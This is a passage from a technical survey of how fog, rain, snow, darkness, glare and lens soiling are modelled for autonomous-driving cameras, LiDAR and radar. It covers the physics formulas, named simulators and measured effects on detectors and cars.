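The symbols are a trap for anyone who combines these papers. Hahner and colleagues write α for the extinction coefficient and use β for the backscattering coefficient, which describes how much light the droplets return. They set it to 0.046/MOR, about 65 times smaller than the extinction coefficient of 3/MOR. (This section uses β for extinction throughout.)

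They also had to guess how the LiDAR adjusts its own sensitivity, because the manufacturer has not disclosed it. They stretched the simulated intensities to fill the sensor's full scale. Their algorithm never deletes a point, although a real LiDAR reports nothing when every echo is too weak.

Meteorological optical range (MOR) alone does not determine how much light fog sends back to a LiDAR, because two fogs with the same MOR can have droplets of different sizes. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) compared estimates based on MOR alone with calculations from droplet sizes. The results were comparable in moderate fog. In strong advection fog, which forms when moist air drifts over a colder surface, the droplet calculation gave more false points, and detection accuracy for cars fell by about 10%.

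Radar needs almost no fog model, because its waves are hundreds of times longer than a fog droplet is wide.

### Drop sizes and the effect of rain on LiDAR

Weather services measure rain in millimetres per hour. Halder and colleagues call about 10 mm/h moderate and more than 50 mm/h heavy, and note that rates above 200 mm/h outside the tropics usually last only minutes. But a millimetre of water can fall as many small drops or a few large ones, and these affect a sensor differently. Simulators therefore need a drop-size distribution. The usual choice is a formula that Marshall and Palmer published in 1948:

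N(D) = 8000 exp(−ΛD), with Λ = 4.1 R^(−0.21)

N(D) is the number of drops per cubic metre of air for each millimetre of diameter, D is the diameter in millimetres, and R is the rainfall rate in mm/h. Large drops become rarer as Λ increases.

This formula gives about 3,200 drops per cubic metre of air at 10 mm/h and 4,400 at 50 mm/h, an increase of only 40%. The number of drops wider than three millimetres rises from fewer than two to about 20. Heavy rain therefore differs from moderate rain mainly in its large drops, and drawing five times as many streaks does not represent it accurately. The formula is an average, and drop sizes vary between places and storms.

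Rain dims light much less than fog does. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (Kilic, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) cites a formula for the extinction coefficient in rain, 1.45 R^0.64 decibels per kilometre, where R is the rainfall rate in mm/h. The formula agrees with measurements to within 25%. In the units used for fog, it gives 0.0015 per metre at 10 mm/h and 0.0041 at 50 mm/h, which correspond to MORs of about 2,000 and 730 metres. Even heavy rain therefore dims light only about as much as thin fog. Most of its other effects come from individual drops and wet surfaces.

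Kilic and colleagues' simulator, LISA, combines this average dimming with randomly placed drops. For each point in a clear scan, it calculates the volume of the laser beam between the sensor and the object. The beam is a narrow cone that widens by about three millimetres per metre. LISA uses the Marshall-Palmer formula to calculate how many drops the cone should contain, then gives each one a random size and position. More drops land in the far part of the cone because it is wider there, but nearer drops return more light.

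LISA then compares the strongest echo from a drop with the echo from the object. If both are too weak to detect, the point disappears. If the drop's echo is stronger, the point moves to the drop. Otherwise the point stays at roughly the right distance, with a lower intensity and a small random error that grows as the echo weakens. For fog, LISA uses a simpler version that can delete points but cannot create false ones, so its errors are the opposite of those in the fog model of Hahner and colleagues.

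The choice of simulator can matter more than the choice of detector. Kilic and colleagues applied three simulators to the same dataset, with rainfall rates from the same distribution, and tested a detector called PV-RCNN. Its score for cars of medium difficulty was 79% in clear weather. It stayed at 79% with an adapted fog simulator, fell to 56% with LISA and to 18% with an older rain model. PV-RCNN dates from 2020, but the spread reflects disagreement between the simulators, which a newer detector would not remove. (On a different dataset, LISA's rain also lowered the scores more than real rain did, though nobody had matched the amounts of rain.)

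Rain affects even radar, as Xia, Zhao and colleagues note in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026). A large raindrop is about as big as the radar's wavelength, so drops scatter part of the signal. This weakens echoes from distant objects and adds clutter (unwanted echoes from the rain).

### Drawing rain into a photograph

In camera images, distant rain looks like a grey veil and nearby rain appears as streaks. Halder and colleagues built a simulator that draws both, and *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder and colleagues, 2020) extended it. Users supply a clear image, a depth map, the camera's calibration and exposure time, the car's speed, and a rainfall rate.

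The veil consists of the drops that are too small or too far away to fill a pixel, which are about 99% of the drops in a typical driving camera's view. The simulator treats them like a thin fog, with t = exp(−0.312 R^0.67 d). If d is in kilometres, this matches the formula in LISA almost exactly, and both give an attenuation coefficient of 1.46 per kilometre at 10 mm/h.

To draw rain streaks, a particle simulator calculates the path of every visible drop at least one millimetre wide. In a five-millisecond exposure, a drop falling at eight metres per second moves four centimetres, so it leaves a line in the image. A car at 50 km/h moves seven centimetres in the same time, so the line slants. The simulator then picks the best match from a library of streak images, which show how falling drops wobble, and bends it to fit the path.

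The brightness of a streak is harder to model because a drop acts as a wide-angle lens. It gathers light from a field of view of 165 degrees, while the camera sees only 70 to 100 degrees, so the simulator has to estimate the rest of the surroundings from the photograph. It then blurs the out-of-focus streaks and blends them with the background, which remains visible because a drop covers any one pixel for only part of the exposure. Finally, it restores the image's original average brightness, as a camera's automatic exposure would.

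Tremblay and colleagues acknowledge that their physical method leaves out wetness, reflections and clouds, so its images show correct rain streaks over a dry street. A wet road mirrors headlights, traffic lights and the sky, and is darker than a dry road between those reflections. To draw the reflections properly, the simulator would need the shape of the scene and the direction of every light, including lights outside the picture.

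The wet look came from CycleGAN, a neural network that learns to translate between two sets of photographs, in this case clear and rainy ones. Sixty-seven people rated the realism of the images. Their ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.77 for real rain photographs, 0.68 for the network's images, 0.52 for the network and physical simulation combined, and 0.44 for the simulation alone. But the network drew the reflection of a pole in the middle of a street where there was no pole. It also blurred whole images, apparently because many of the rainy photographs it was trained on had drops on the lens. Users could not choose the amount of rain it added.

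Wet roads need a different model for LiDAR because water makes the surface more like a mirror, so the pulse reflects down the road instead of returning to the sensor. In *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022) calculate this effect from the angle of the beam and the depth of the water. They treat the road as a rough surface with hollows 1.2 millimetres deep. A film 0.6 millimetres deep fills half of that, so they weight the dry and wet reflections equally. If the resulting echo is below the sensor's noise level, they delete the point. In the real data they examined, wet roads, rather than anything in the air, were the main reason for missing points on the road surface.

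### Falling snow and lying snow

Most datasets use "snow" for both falling snow and snow on the ground, but either can occur without the other. A road may stay white for a week after snowfall ends, or stay bare through an hour of light snowfall.

Falling flakes affect the path between the sensor and the scene. The snowfall simulator of Hahner and colleagues scatters random flakes around the car, separately for each of the LiDAR's scan lines. It models them as opaque balls that reflect 90% of the light they block. Flake sizes follow a measured distribution, the number of flakes depends on the snowfall rate (up to 2.5 mm/h, measured as melted water), and no two flakes may overlap. The simulator then calculates how much of each beam each flake blocks. A three-millimetre flake can block all of a beam at one metre, where the beam is three millimetres wide, but only about a tenth of it at ten metres,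 where it is three centimetres wide.

Each flake sends back an echo in proportion to the share of the beam it blocks, and the light that passes between the flakes reaches the object. The simulator adds up the echoes, which can overlap because the pulse is several metres long, and reports the highest peak. If that peak comes from a flake, the LiDAR reports a false point and misses the object. Beams that meet no flake stay unchanged. LISA weakens every beam according to how far it travels, which suits fog better than snow.

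Fog and snow differ enough physically that training a detector for one does not help it in the other. Hahner and colleagues trained seven detectors on simulated fog and tested them in real snow, and most did slightly worse than when trained without simulated weather. Training on simulated snowfall together with wet roads raised the scores of all seven in heavy snow, though by at most about two percentage points.

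Settled snow changes the scene itself. It hides lane markings and kerbs, turns dark asphalt white, and changes the outlines of parked cars. In the fog equation, this changes J, whatever the value of t. A simulator therefore has to identify which pixels belong to the road, the pavement and the roofs, and estimate what they would look like under snow.

In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) edited the 7,481 labelled images of KITTI, a well-known driving dataset, with separate controls for fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground. They allowed rain with snow on the ground but never with falling snow. They edited surfaces first, then lighting, then added haze and finally visible drops or flakes, so fog covers a snowy road as it would in reality.

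Dry flakes absorb little of a radar's signal, because ice absorbs radio waves far less than liquid water does. Melting flakes absorb more.

### Overlays, weather chambers and generative editing

Many benchmarks use overlays, which take less work than physical simulation. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) simulates fog, snow and rain by blending layers of noise or other degradation into camera images and adjusting brightness and contrast. For LiDAR, it removes, shifts and adds points. It uses three severity levels but doesn't state visibility in metres or rainfall in mm/h. An overlay needs only the clear image, so researchers can quickly apply it to any image dataset. But an overlay that ignores distance hides a car ten metres away as much as one a hundred metres away, whereas real fog hides the farther car more.

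A weather chamber is a hall or outdoor track where nozzles make artificial fog or rain around real objects. Its main advantage is that the actual sensor records the data, so the data reflect even the details of the sensor that its manufacturer keeps secret. Test teams can also repeat a condition and record the same scene without it. However, they need the facility, the vehicle and objects to record, and space is limited. According to the LiDAR fog paper by Hahner and colleagues, one earlier fog simulation aimed only to reproduce measurements from a chamber 30 metres long. Test teams cannot record a truck at 100 metres in a chamber of that length.

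The rainfall that reaches a sensor in a test chamber can differ from the chamber's setting. Xia and colleagues cite measurements from CARISSMA, a German test facility, where a setting of 50 mm/h produced an average of 31 mm/h. At the French facility PAVIN, a setting of 17 mm/h produced 19 mm/h, and a setting of 175 mm/h produced 139 mm/h. Nozzles can also make unnatural drops. In one series of LiDAR tests between 20 and 120 mm/h, the number of points on a target fell as the rain increased but partly recovered at the highest setting. The researchers attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which had altered the size and spread of the drops.

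Generative editing uses a neural network to redraw a clear image in different weather. It can add details that equations leave out, such as puddles, dull light and an overcast sky. CycleGAN is an early example. Mohamed and Huang describe newer methods that aim to make detectors more robust by generating street scenes from object layouts or by using visual prompts. However, Mohamed and Huang excluded generative models from their comparison of fog simulators because such models do not generally offer explicit control over visibility. For example, a request for "dense fog" could produce a visibility (MOR) of 40 metres in one image and 120 metres in the next.

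A network that can add the reflection of a pole can also remove a distant cyclist or change the outline of a van, which would make the original labels wrong. Someone has to check for this, either by eye or with a second network, which also makes mistakes.

Li and colleagues avoid both problems by using neural networks only to estimate depth and to label each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. They then edit the image with explicit rules. For fog they set t = exp(−0.06sd), where s runs from 0 to 1 in eight equal steps, so the strongest setting is the 50-metre fog of the worked example. Visibility falls much more in the early steps than in the later ones. The first step takes the MOR from unlimited to 400 metres and the second to 200, while the last takes it only from 57 to 50. For rain and snow they fix the random pattern for each image, so a higher setting adds particles without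 rearranging those already there, and rearrangement can't explain a change in a detector's score.

| Method | What it needs | What the user controls | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical simulation, camera | Clear image and depth map; for rain, also exposure time and car speed | MOR, or rainfall in mm/h | Wet surfaces, spray, uneven fog |
| Physical simulation, LiDAR | Clear scan, beam width and pulse length | MOR, rain or snowfall in mm/h, depth of water on the road | Spray, undisclosed signal processing |
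| Image overlay | Clear image | Severity level | Distance, physical units |
| Weather chamber | Real sensor, targets and a test facility | Nominal visibility or rainfall | Long distances, ordinary traffic, natural drop sizes |
| Generative editing | Clear image, trained network, often a prompt or example | Kind of weather, often not its amount | Reliable geometry and labels |

Physical simulation is the best starting point for testing a detector against a requirement such as "works down to an MOR of 100 metres", because the requirement and the simulator use the same unit. A chamber is better for finding out how a particular LiDAR handles a weak echo. If a vehicle combines camera and LiDAR data, the simulated weather must match in both at each moment. Clear2Fog sets the fog in both from one visibility value, assuming that fog dims infrared laser light as much as visible light.

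### Uneven fog, spray and changed traffic

Most fog simulators use the same β everywhere, but real fog drifts in banks. The equation can handle this if t = exp(−βd) becomes

t = exp(−∫β(r) dr)

where β(r) is the extinction coefficient at distance r, and the integral adds it up along the line of sight. Imagine a bank of fog ten metres thick with β = 0.3 per metre. Looking through it removes as much light as looking through 50 metres of uniform fog with β = 0.06. But everything in front of the bank is perfectly clear, and a car just behind it is nearly invisible. A detector might do well in uniform fog and still fail here. Some simulators vary β with random, cloud-like patterns, which makes the fog look more natural, though the patterns are not measurements of real fog banks.

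Spray behind a lorry on a wet motorway is an extreme case of the same thing. It forms a dense moving cloud directly in front of a following car's sensors, and it depends on the lorry's speed, its tyres and the water on the road as well as on the rainfall. None of the rain simulators described here includes it, though Kilic and colleagues suggest that users could add uneven clouds of particles by hand. The closest real test is a motorway scene in the snowfall study of Hahner and colleagues, where the car ahead whirled up a cloud of snow. Of the versions of PV-RCNN compared there, only the one trained on their simulated snow and wet roads detected that car, an encouraging result, though from only one scene.

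Simulated weather also leaves clear-day traffic unchanged. Mohamed and Huang note that fewer vehicles and pedestrians are usually out in fog, so real foggy images contain fewer objects. The remaining drivers may slow down and switch on their fog lamps, and pedestrians in the rain put up umbrellas and hoods. A fog simulator that starts from a sunny street keeps its sharp shadows, unlit cars and crowds. In the mixture formula, it can supply p(x | s, c), but not the scenes that occur in fog. Developers need recordings or traffic counts from real foggy days to model those scenes.

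## How darkness and glare are modelled

Fog, rain and snow change light on its way to the camera. In darkness, too little light reaches the camera for it to measure well, and in glare, too much arrives in one place. A model of darkness or glare has to include the camera, because two cameras pointed at the same dark street can record very different images.

### From photons to pixel values

EMVA 1288, the European Machine Vision Association's standard for testing cameras (EMVA, 2021), sets out the usual model of a pixel. During the exposure, photons hit the pixel, and a certain share of them free electrons, which the pixel collects. The camera converts this charge into a voltage, amplifies it and rounds it to a whole number.

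Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N electrons on average collects a few more in one image and a few less in the next. Engineers call this variation shot noise. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation is √N, even in a perfect camera. The electronics add read noise, with a standard deviation of r electrons however bright the scene is. The two variances add up, which gives the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

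SNR = N / √(N + r²)

(The standard's own version has another small term for the rounding.)

When r is negligible, the ratio is √N, which is 100 for a pixel with N = 10,000 and 10 for a pixel with N = 100. Suppose a pedestrian's coat is 10% darker than the wall behind it. If a pixel collects 10,000 electrons from the wall, the difference is 1,000 electrons, or ten times the noise. If it collects 100, the difference is 10 electrons, which is equal to the noise. A detector can still find a nearby pedestrian by combining thousands of noisy pixels, but a distant pedestrian covers far fewer pixels.

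Read noise matters most in the darkest areas. An r of 5 lowers the ratio only from 10 to 8.9 when N = 100, but from 3.2 to 1.7 when N = 10. Night streets can be about that dark. Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024) estimate in *ISETHDR* that large parts of a night driving scene yield only a few dozen photons per pixel in a 16-millisecond exposure, given small pixels and a typical lens.

Pixels also saturate, and a saturated pixel outputs its maximum value however much more light arrives. Dynamic range is the ratio of the saturation level to the faintest signal that equals its own noise. For a sensor that saturates at 10,000 electrons and has a read noise of 2 electrons, the faintest signal is about 2.6 electrons, so the dynamic range is roughly 3,900 to 1. But headlamps and streetlights can be 100,000 times brighter than the dark areas near them, according to Liu and colleagues, so this sensor cannot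 capture both in one exposure.

Automatic exposure sets how long the pixels collect light and how much the result is amplified. Amplification brightens the image but multiplies the shot noise along with the signal. A longer exposure improves the signal-to-noise ratio but causes more blur and saturation. Tone mapping then reduces the sensor's range to the 256 levels of an ordinary image, usually by brightening the dark parts and compressing the bright ones. Reading the sensor's raw values, which may be what Tesla means by "direct photon counting", avoids the losses from tone mapping but cannot recover a saturated pixel.

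### Why a darkened photograph is not a night photograph

The simplest way to imitate night is to lower the brightness of a daytime photograph, but the result matches real night only weakly. For example, if a daytime pixel has a signal of 10,000 electrons and noise of 100, multiplying it by 0.01 gives a signal of 100 and noise of 1. A real pixel that collects 100 electrons has noise of 10, which is ten times as much.

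To add the right noise, a simulator has to follow the order of events in the camera:

1. It reverses the tone mapping, so that pixel values are proportional to light again.
2. It scales each value to the number of electrons the pixel would collect at night.
3. It draws a random count from a Poisson distribution with that mean and adds random read noise.
4. It cuts off anything above the saturation level and rounds the rest.
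5. It applies the camera's own processing, including tone mapping.

Earlier pipelines often added noise to the finished image, as *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) points out. This gives the noise the wrong pattern, because a camera works out each pixel's missing colours from its neighbours, which spreads sensor noise between them.

Many simulators also merge shot and read noise into a single bell curve whose variance grows with the signal. *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025) uses this shortcut, while *ELVIS* (2025) argues that it fails in low light. The objection makes sense at very low electron counts, because a bell curve with a mean and variance of 2 puts about 8% of its weight below zero, and a pixel can't collect a negative number of electrons. The problem practically disappears at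 100 electrons.

Real cameras have further flaws that only show in the dark. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) lists banding (faint stripes across the image) and dark shading among the effects that a realistic model must include. These effects differ from camera to camera, so engineers must calibrate the model for each camera and sensitivity setting.

Even perfectly modelled sensor noise does not correct the lighting when a daytime image is converted to night. Two pedestrians 20 and 40 metres from a car receive the same light from a daytime sky, but under the car's headlamps the farther one receives about a quarter as much as the nearer one, and someone outside the beam gets almost none. The conversion also has to light up windows, tail lights and streetlights, and remove the shadows cast by the sun.

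Liu and colleagues handle the lamps by rendering each of 2,000 computer-generated road scenes four times, lit only by the sky, by headlamps, by streetlights, or by the remaining lamps. Light from separate sources adds up, so a weighted sum of the four images gives any mixture:

L = w₁L(sky) + w₂L(headlamps) + w₃L(streetlights) + w₄L(other)

To turn day into night, the user lowers w₁ by several orders of magnitude and leaves the headlamp brightness unchanged. This method needs a complete 3D scene. *NPSim* (2025) proposes starting from a real daytime photograph, estimating the shapes and materials in it, and tracing rays from artificial lamps. It presents results for the reconstructed shapes but only plans for testing the full pipeline, so it is not yet known how well the method reproduces night.

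Motion blur depends on exposure time. A pedestrian crossing at 1.4 metres per second moves 0.7 centimetres in 5 milliseconds and 5.6 centimetres in 40 milliseconds. If one pixel covers a centimetre at the pedestrian's distance, the longer exposure smears the pedestrian by five or six pixels. A single daytime photograph doesn't record how fast anything was moving, so the simulator needs video or an assumed speed. The scenes of Liu and colleagues are static and contain no motion blur.

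### What happens around a bright light

Every lens spreads some of a lamp's light onto pixels outside the lamp's own image. The point spread function describes where the light from a single point lands, usually in a bright centre surrounded by a wide, faint halo. Suppose a lamp is bright enough to give each of its pixels a million electrons, if they could hold that many. A neighbouring pixel that receives 1% as much light gets 10,000 electrons, enough to saturate the sensor in the earlier example. The resulting white patch is therefore much larger than the lamp.

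The patch of glare also grows with exposure time. Liu and colleagues photographed cyclists at night with headlamps behind them and simulated a similar scene with a model of the same phone camera. As the exposure rose from 5 to 40 milliseconds, the cyclists first became easier to see, but then the glare covered much of them. The real and simulated patches were very similar in size.

Wu, He and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Neural Networks for Flare Removal*, show how to calculate the point spread function from the lens opening. They describe the opening by how much light passes at each point and how far the lens delays the light wave there:

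P(u, v) = A(u, v) exp(iφ(u, v))

Here A is the transmission and φ is the delay. The point spread function is the squared magnitude of the Fourier transform of P. For a clean round opening, A is 1 inside the circle and 0 outside. Adding random dots and lines to A imitates dust and scratches, which produce haze and streaks around the lamp. Wu and colleagues repeated the calculation for 73 wavelengths to get the colours right.

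They then added the resulting flare images to ordinary photographs. Liu and colleagues object that this doesn't give the right flare for a lamp of visible size, because every point on the lamp produces its own copy of the pattern. The correct operation is a convolution, which adds up all those copies. The lamp's true brightness is also unknown, since an ordinary photograph shows only that it saturated the pixel. Adding a ready-made flare can still be good enough for training a network, but it is weak evidence of what a particular camera would record.

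Light that scatters more widely lays a veil over the whole image. *Hidden Hazards* (Guo and Song, 2026) includes such a veil in HIDE, its benchmark for driving software. At severity level 5, the veil changes a pixel value x to 0.65x + 0.35. This has the same form as the fog equation with t = 0.65, but does not depend on distance. A coat's brightness rises from 0.1 to 0.415 and a wall's from 0.5 to 0.675, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.26.

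Real stray light degrades an image more than that formula suggests, because it also adds shot noise. Suppose a pedestrian differs by 100 electrons from a background of 400. The noise is about 20 electrons, a fifth of the difference. If stray light adds 10,000 electrons to every pixel, the noise rises to about 102, roughly the size of the difference. Software can subtract the average stray light afterwards, but it can't remove the noise that light added.

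Lens ghosts are separate bright spots or arcs caused by light that bounces between glass surfaces before it reaches the sensor. An uncoated surface reflects about 4% of the light and a coated one less than 1%. The light has to bounce twice, so in a coated lens less than 0.01% of it follows any one path, but a lens with five glass elements has ten surfaces and 45 possible pairs of surfaces that can produce a ghost. Ghosts usually lie on the line from the lamp through the image centre.

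Ghosts are hard to calculate because lens makers seldom publish their designs. Wu and colleagues measured them by turning a phone camera in front of a bright lamp in a dark room and taking a picture every 0.15 degrees. Cameras with the same lens design have similar ghosts, so a car maker could do this once per lens design. *FlareX* (2025) combines flare drawn onto images with flare rendered in 3D. Its examples include bicycles and motorcycles that a detector missed until software removed the flare.

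A wet road produces glare outside the camera. By the standard equations for reflection, flat water reflects about 2% of light arriving from straight above, but over 40% of light arriving at eight degrees above the surface. A car's camera sees the road ten metres ahead at roughly that angle, so the reflection of a headlamp can saturate pixels and cause stray light just as the headlamp does. Cleaning the lens reduces scatter inside the camera but does not remove the reflection on the road.

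| Effect | How to simulate it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation around the source | Convolve the scene with the point spread function, then cut off at the saturation level | Lamp's true brightness and size, exposure time, saturation level |
| Stray light across the image | Use a point spread function with a wide skirt, or add a uniform veil | Shape of the lens opening, dust and scratches, or a measured veil |
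| Lens ghosts | Trace rays through the lens, or add measured ghosts | Lens design and coatings, or laboratory images of that lens model |
| Wet-road reflections | Trace rays in a 3D scene, then apply the camera model | Depth and roughness of the water, positions and beams of the lamps, camera height |

Some of these data are becoming easier to compare. In March 2025, IEEE (2025) published an automotive camera standard that covers tests for flare, noise and dynamic range.

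### Headlamps, tunnels and low sun

Simulated headlamps need a visible surface and a limited beam, because a lamp facing the camera looks very different from one turned away. Flashing lamps also change from frame to frame. *PaniCar* (2025) filmed a car with emergency lights from five metres away and ran four older detectors on the video. Their confidence scores for the car stayed high in good ambient light or with the emergency lights off, but varied more widely in the dark with the lights flashing.

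At a tunnel exit, the camera's exposure is still set for the dark interior when the bright opening comes into view, so the image is overexposed. Guo and Song imitate this with a curve that brightens the whole image and compresses its highlights. At level 5, pixel values of 0.5 and 0.8 become about 0.92 and 0.99, which reduces the difference between them from 0.3 to about 0.07. Automatic exposure corrects the problem within a fraction of a second, but a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 14 metres in half a second. A test on single images cannot show whether the software uses earlier frames to compensate during that time.

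Low sun saturates part of the image, reduces contrast in the rest through scattered light, and lights pedestrians from behind, so the side facing the camera is in shadow. It can stay in view for minutes, depending on the season and the direction of the road.

High-dynamic-range sensors record bright and dark areas at once. Liu and colleagues simulated a design in which every pixel contains a large light detector and a small one that is 100 times less sensitive. The camera uses the small detector when the large one saturates. This preserved detail both inside a tunnel and at its exit, and made a motorcyclist beside a headlamp easier to see. However, the design does not remove stray light, which is already present when light reaches the sensor. The small detector also collects few photons. When the large detector reaches 10,000 electrons, the small one has 100, so the signal-to-noise ratio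 drops from 100 to 10 at the changeover.

The dual-detector design did not significantly change an object detector's scores across the whole simulated dataset. The score for cars was 0.39 with or without it, and the score for people rose from 0.224 to 0.244. Liu and colleagues argue that the design has a large benefit in particular scenes, which is lost in the average. This is plausible because few of the scenes may depend on the brightest pixels.

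### LiDAR and radar

Darkness doesn't degrade LiDAR, but direct sun can. Filters block most sunlight, and the rest adds background photons to the laser's echo. If the echo produces N electrons, the background adds B and the read noise is r, the signal-to-noise ratio is N / √(N + B + r²). When r is negligible, an echo of 100 electrons has a ratio of 10 in the dark and 5 when B is 300. Distant objects are affected most because their echoes are weak.

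LiDAR also has its own kind of glare, which produces ghost points. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (2026) removes them with a calibration specific to each sensor, but dust, condensation or scratches could make that calibration wrong. The method has not yet been tested in outdoor traffic, where sunlight is stronger.

Radar works equally well by day and night because sunlight contains very little energy at the radar's wavelength of four millimetres. Simulators can therefore normally leave radar data unchanged when they model darkness or glare.

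### Measured effects on detectors and cars

*Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tests Pedestron, a specialised pedestrian detector, and YOLO26x, a recent general one, on EuroCity Persons, a set of 47,300 street images from 12 European countries. It scores them by log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over nine settings, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. The "reasonable" group leaves out the smallest and most hidden pedestrians.

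| Detector and training | All, day | All, night | Reasonable, day | Reasonable, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestron, day images | 14% | 20% | 4% | 11% |
| YOLO26x, day images | 15% | 19% | 4% | 10% |
| Pedestron, retrained on night images | – | 14% | – | 7% |
| YOLO26x, retrained on night images | – | 16% | – | 7% |

The miss rate for pedestrians who should be fairly easy to see more than doubled at night. Retraining on 4,000 real night images removed most of the gap for pedestrians overall, but only about half of it for this easier group.

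George and colleagues also retrained the detectors on daytime images that neural networks had altered to look like night. Their own method lowered Pedestron's overall miss rate at night from 20% to 16%. Images from CycleGAN-Turbo raised it to 21% and those from InstructPix2Pix to 37%, although InstructPix2Pix's images were also much smaller. CycleGAN-Turbo's images were closer to real night images than InstructPix2Pix's by a standard measure of image similarity, but they didn't help either. As with generative editing of weather, the altered images may no longer match their labels.

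The day and night images show different streets and people, so darkness may not explain the whole gap. *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of motorway roadworks, warns against comparing its day and night scores, because the night test leaves out buses, motorcycles and pedestrians. *DarkDriving* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison because its 9,538 pairs of day and night images were taken from matching positions on a closed test field.

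For glare, Guo and Song tested driving software that plans a path directly from camera images. They took 688 scenes with a road user ahead from nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, and checked whether the planned path would hit anyone. The planner AutoVLA collided in 16.1% of the original scenes, although the human drivers' paths collided in none, so the change in its collision rate under glare matters more than the rate itself.

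With strong simulated glare over the road user, AutoVLA's collision rate rose to 20.9%. When the glare affected only the latest of its four input frames, the rate was 16.6%, within the range of chance. The rate was 19.9% with milder glare over the road user and 15.7% with milder glare on the far side of the image. The effect of position was less clear for another planner, Qwen-Drive. Its collision rate rose by a significant 2.8 percentage points with mild glare on the far side, but by only 0.7 points with strong glare over the road user. Guo and Song's general conclusion that glare away from the road user leaves the plan unchanged therefore fits AutoVLA better than Qwen-Drive.

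Tests of complete cars include the brakes and any other sensors. AAA (2025), the American motoring association, found that automatic braking for pedestrians avoided 60% of collisions at night, up from 0% in its 2019 tests. A robotic adult pedestrian crossed a closed course in front of cars travelling at 25 mph (40 km/h) (Carrier Management, 2025). AAA tested only four cars, all 2024 or 2025 sedans (ConsumerAffairs, *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds*), so 60% is not an estimate for cars in general.

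In AAA's night tests, high-visibility clothing had unpredictable effects, ranging from better avoidance to no detection at all. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a similar problem. Zino, in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*, reports that a Honda CR-V hit the institute's dummy in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for a dummy in reflective clothing. Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) recounts the institute's earlier finding that crash avoidance systems cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but had a negligible effect on dark roads.

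To reproduce the problem with reflective clothing, a simulator would have to model how the strips send headlamp light back towards the car, as well as dim the image. The returned light leaves bright bands on a body that is otherwise almost black.

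## How soiling, damage and ageing are modelled

Dirt and wear vary from sensor to sensor, whereas fog and darkness affect every car on the same road. A car that has driven through a building site may still have mud on its lens on a sunny afternoon, while the car in the next lane has a clean lens.

Soiling is removable matter on a lens, windscreen or sensor cover. It is opaque if nothing shows through it and transparent if the scene stays partly visible. Ageing is lasting change, including both sudden damage, such as a stone chip, and slow deterioration inside the sensor.

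| State | Examples | Effect on a camera image | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque soiling | Dried mud, leaves, packed snow | Hides part of every image | Cleaning, sometimes rain |
| Transparent soiling | Water drops, thin dust, fingerprints | Blurs, distorts or dims part of the image | Cleaning, wind or drying |
| Damage to the glass | Stone chips, scratches, a sand-worn windscreen | Scatters light, especially around lamps | Replacement |
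| Ageing of the sensor or its mounting | Hot pixels, loss of focus, drifting calibration | Bright dots, blur, misplaced objects | Repair or recalibration |

### Why dirt on a lens looks blurred

A camera focused on the road cannot focus on its front glass at the same time. Light from a distant point arrives as a bundle of parallel rays as wide as the lens opening, and the lens gathers the whole bundle into one pixel. A speck on the glass blocks only the rays that hit it. If the opening is 2 millimetres wide and the speck 0.5 millimetres, the speck blocks at most (0.5/2)² of any bundle, or about 6%. The pixel gets slightly darker, but the scene stays visible. A lump of mud 4 millimetres wide can block entire bundles, so it hides part of the scene completely and leaves a patch with blurred edges in the image.

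The brightness I of a pixel behind dirt is roughly

I = (1 − m)J + mS

where J is its brightness with clean glass, m is the share of the bundle that the dirt blocks, and S is the brightness of the dirt itself when sun or headlamps light it up. This has the same form as the fog equation, but m depends on the position in the image and not on the distance to the object.

The soft edge of a patch of dirt covers an angle of about a/z radians, where a is the width of the lens opening and z is its distance from the dirt. For a 2-millimetre opening, that is about 11 degrees if the dirt is 10 millimetres away and about 2 degrees if it is on a windscreen 50 millimetres away. A dirt pattern photographed with one camera therefore has the wrong edge blur for a camera mounted at a different distance from the dirt.

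Water drops need a different model because they bend light. Each drop acts as a small lens, so a pixel behind it receives light from a different part of the scene, usually out of focus. The flare calculation of Wu and colleagues already covers scratches and dust, which scatter light and make glare worse.

If a film of dirt on a LiDAR's cover lets through a share T of the light each way, the echo falls to T² of its clean strength. In clear air, this multiplies the detection range by T, because echoes also weaken with the square of the distance. A film that lets through 70% of the light cuts a detection range of 120 metres to 84 metres.

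### Labelled photographs of real dirt

Most of the early work on camera soiling came from Valeo, a car-parts supplier whose surround-view cameras are mounted on the outside of the car, where the wheels splash them. For *SoilingNet*, Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) collected 76,448 images by taking every tenth frame of short videos, and annotators outlined the dirt by hand. They marked a region as opaque if nobody could tell what was behind it, and as transparent if the scene behind it was blurred or deformed but its colours were still visible. A water drop can be opaque by this definition, and many in the recordings were.

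About 48% of the training images were clean, 26% had only opaque soiling, 10% had only transparent soiling, and 16% had both. These shares don't measure how often lenses get dirty in normal use, because Valeo's team applied much of the dirt themselves. They put a random pattern of dirt on the lens, sent a driver out for a while, and repeated the process (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2019, *Let's Get Dirty*).

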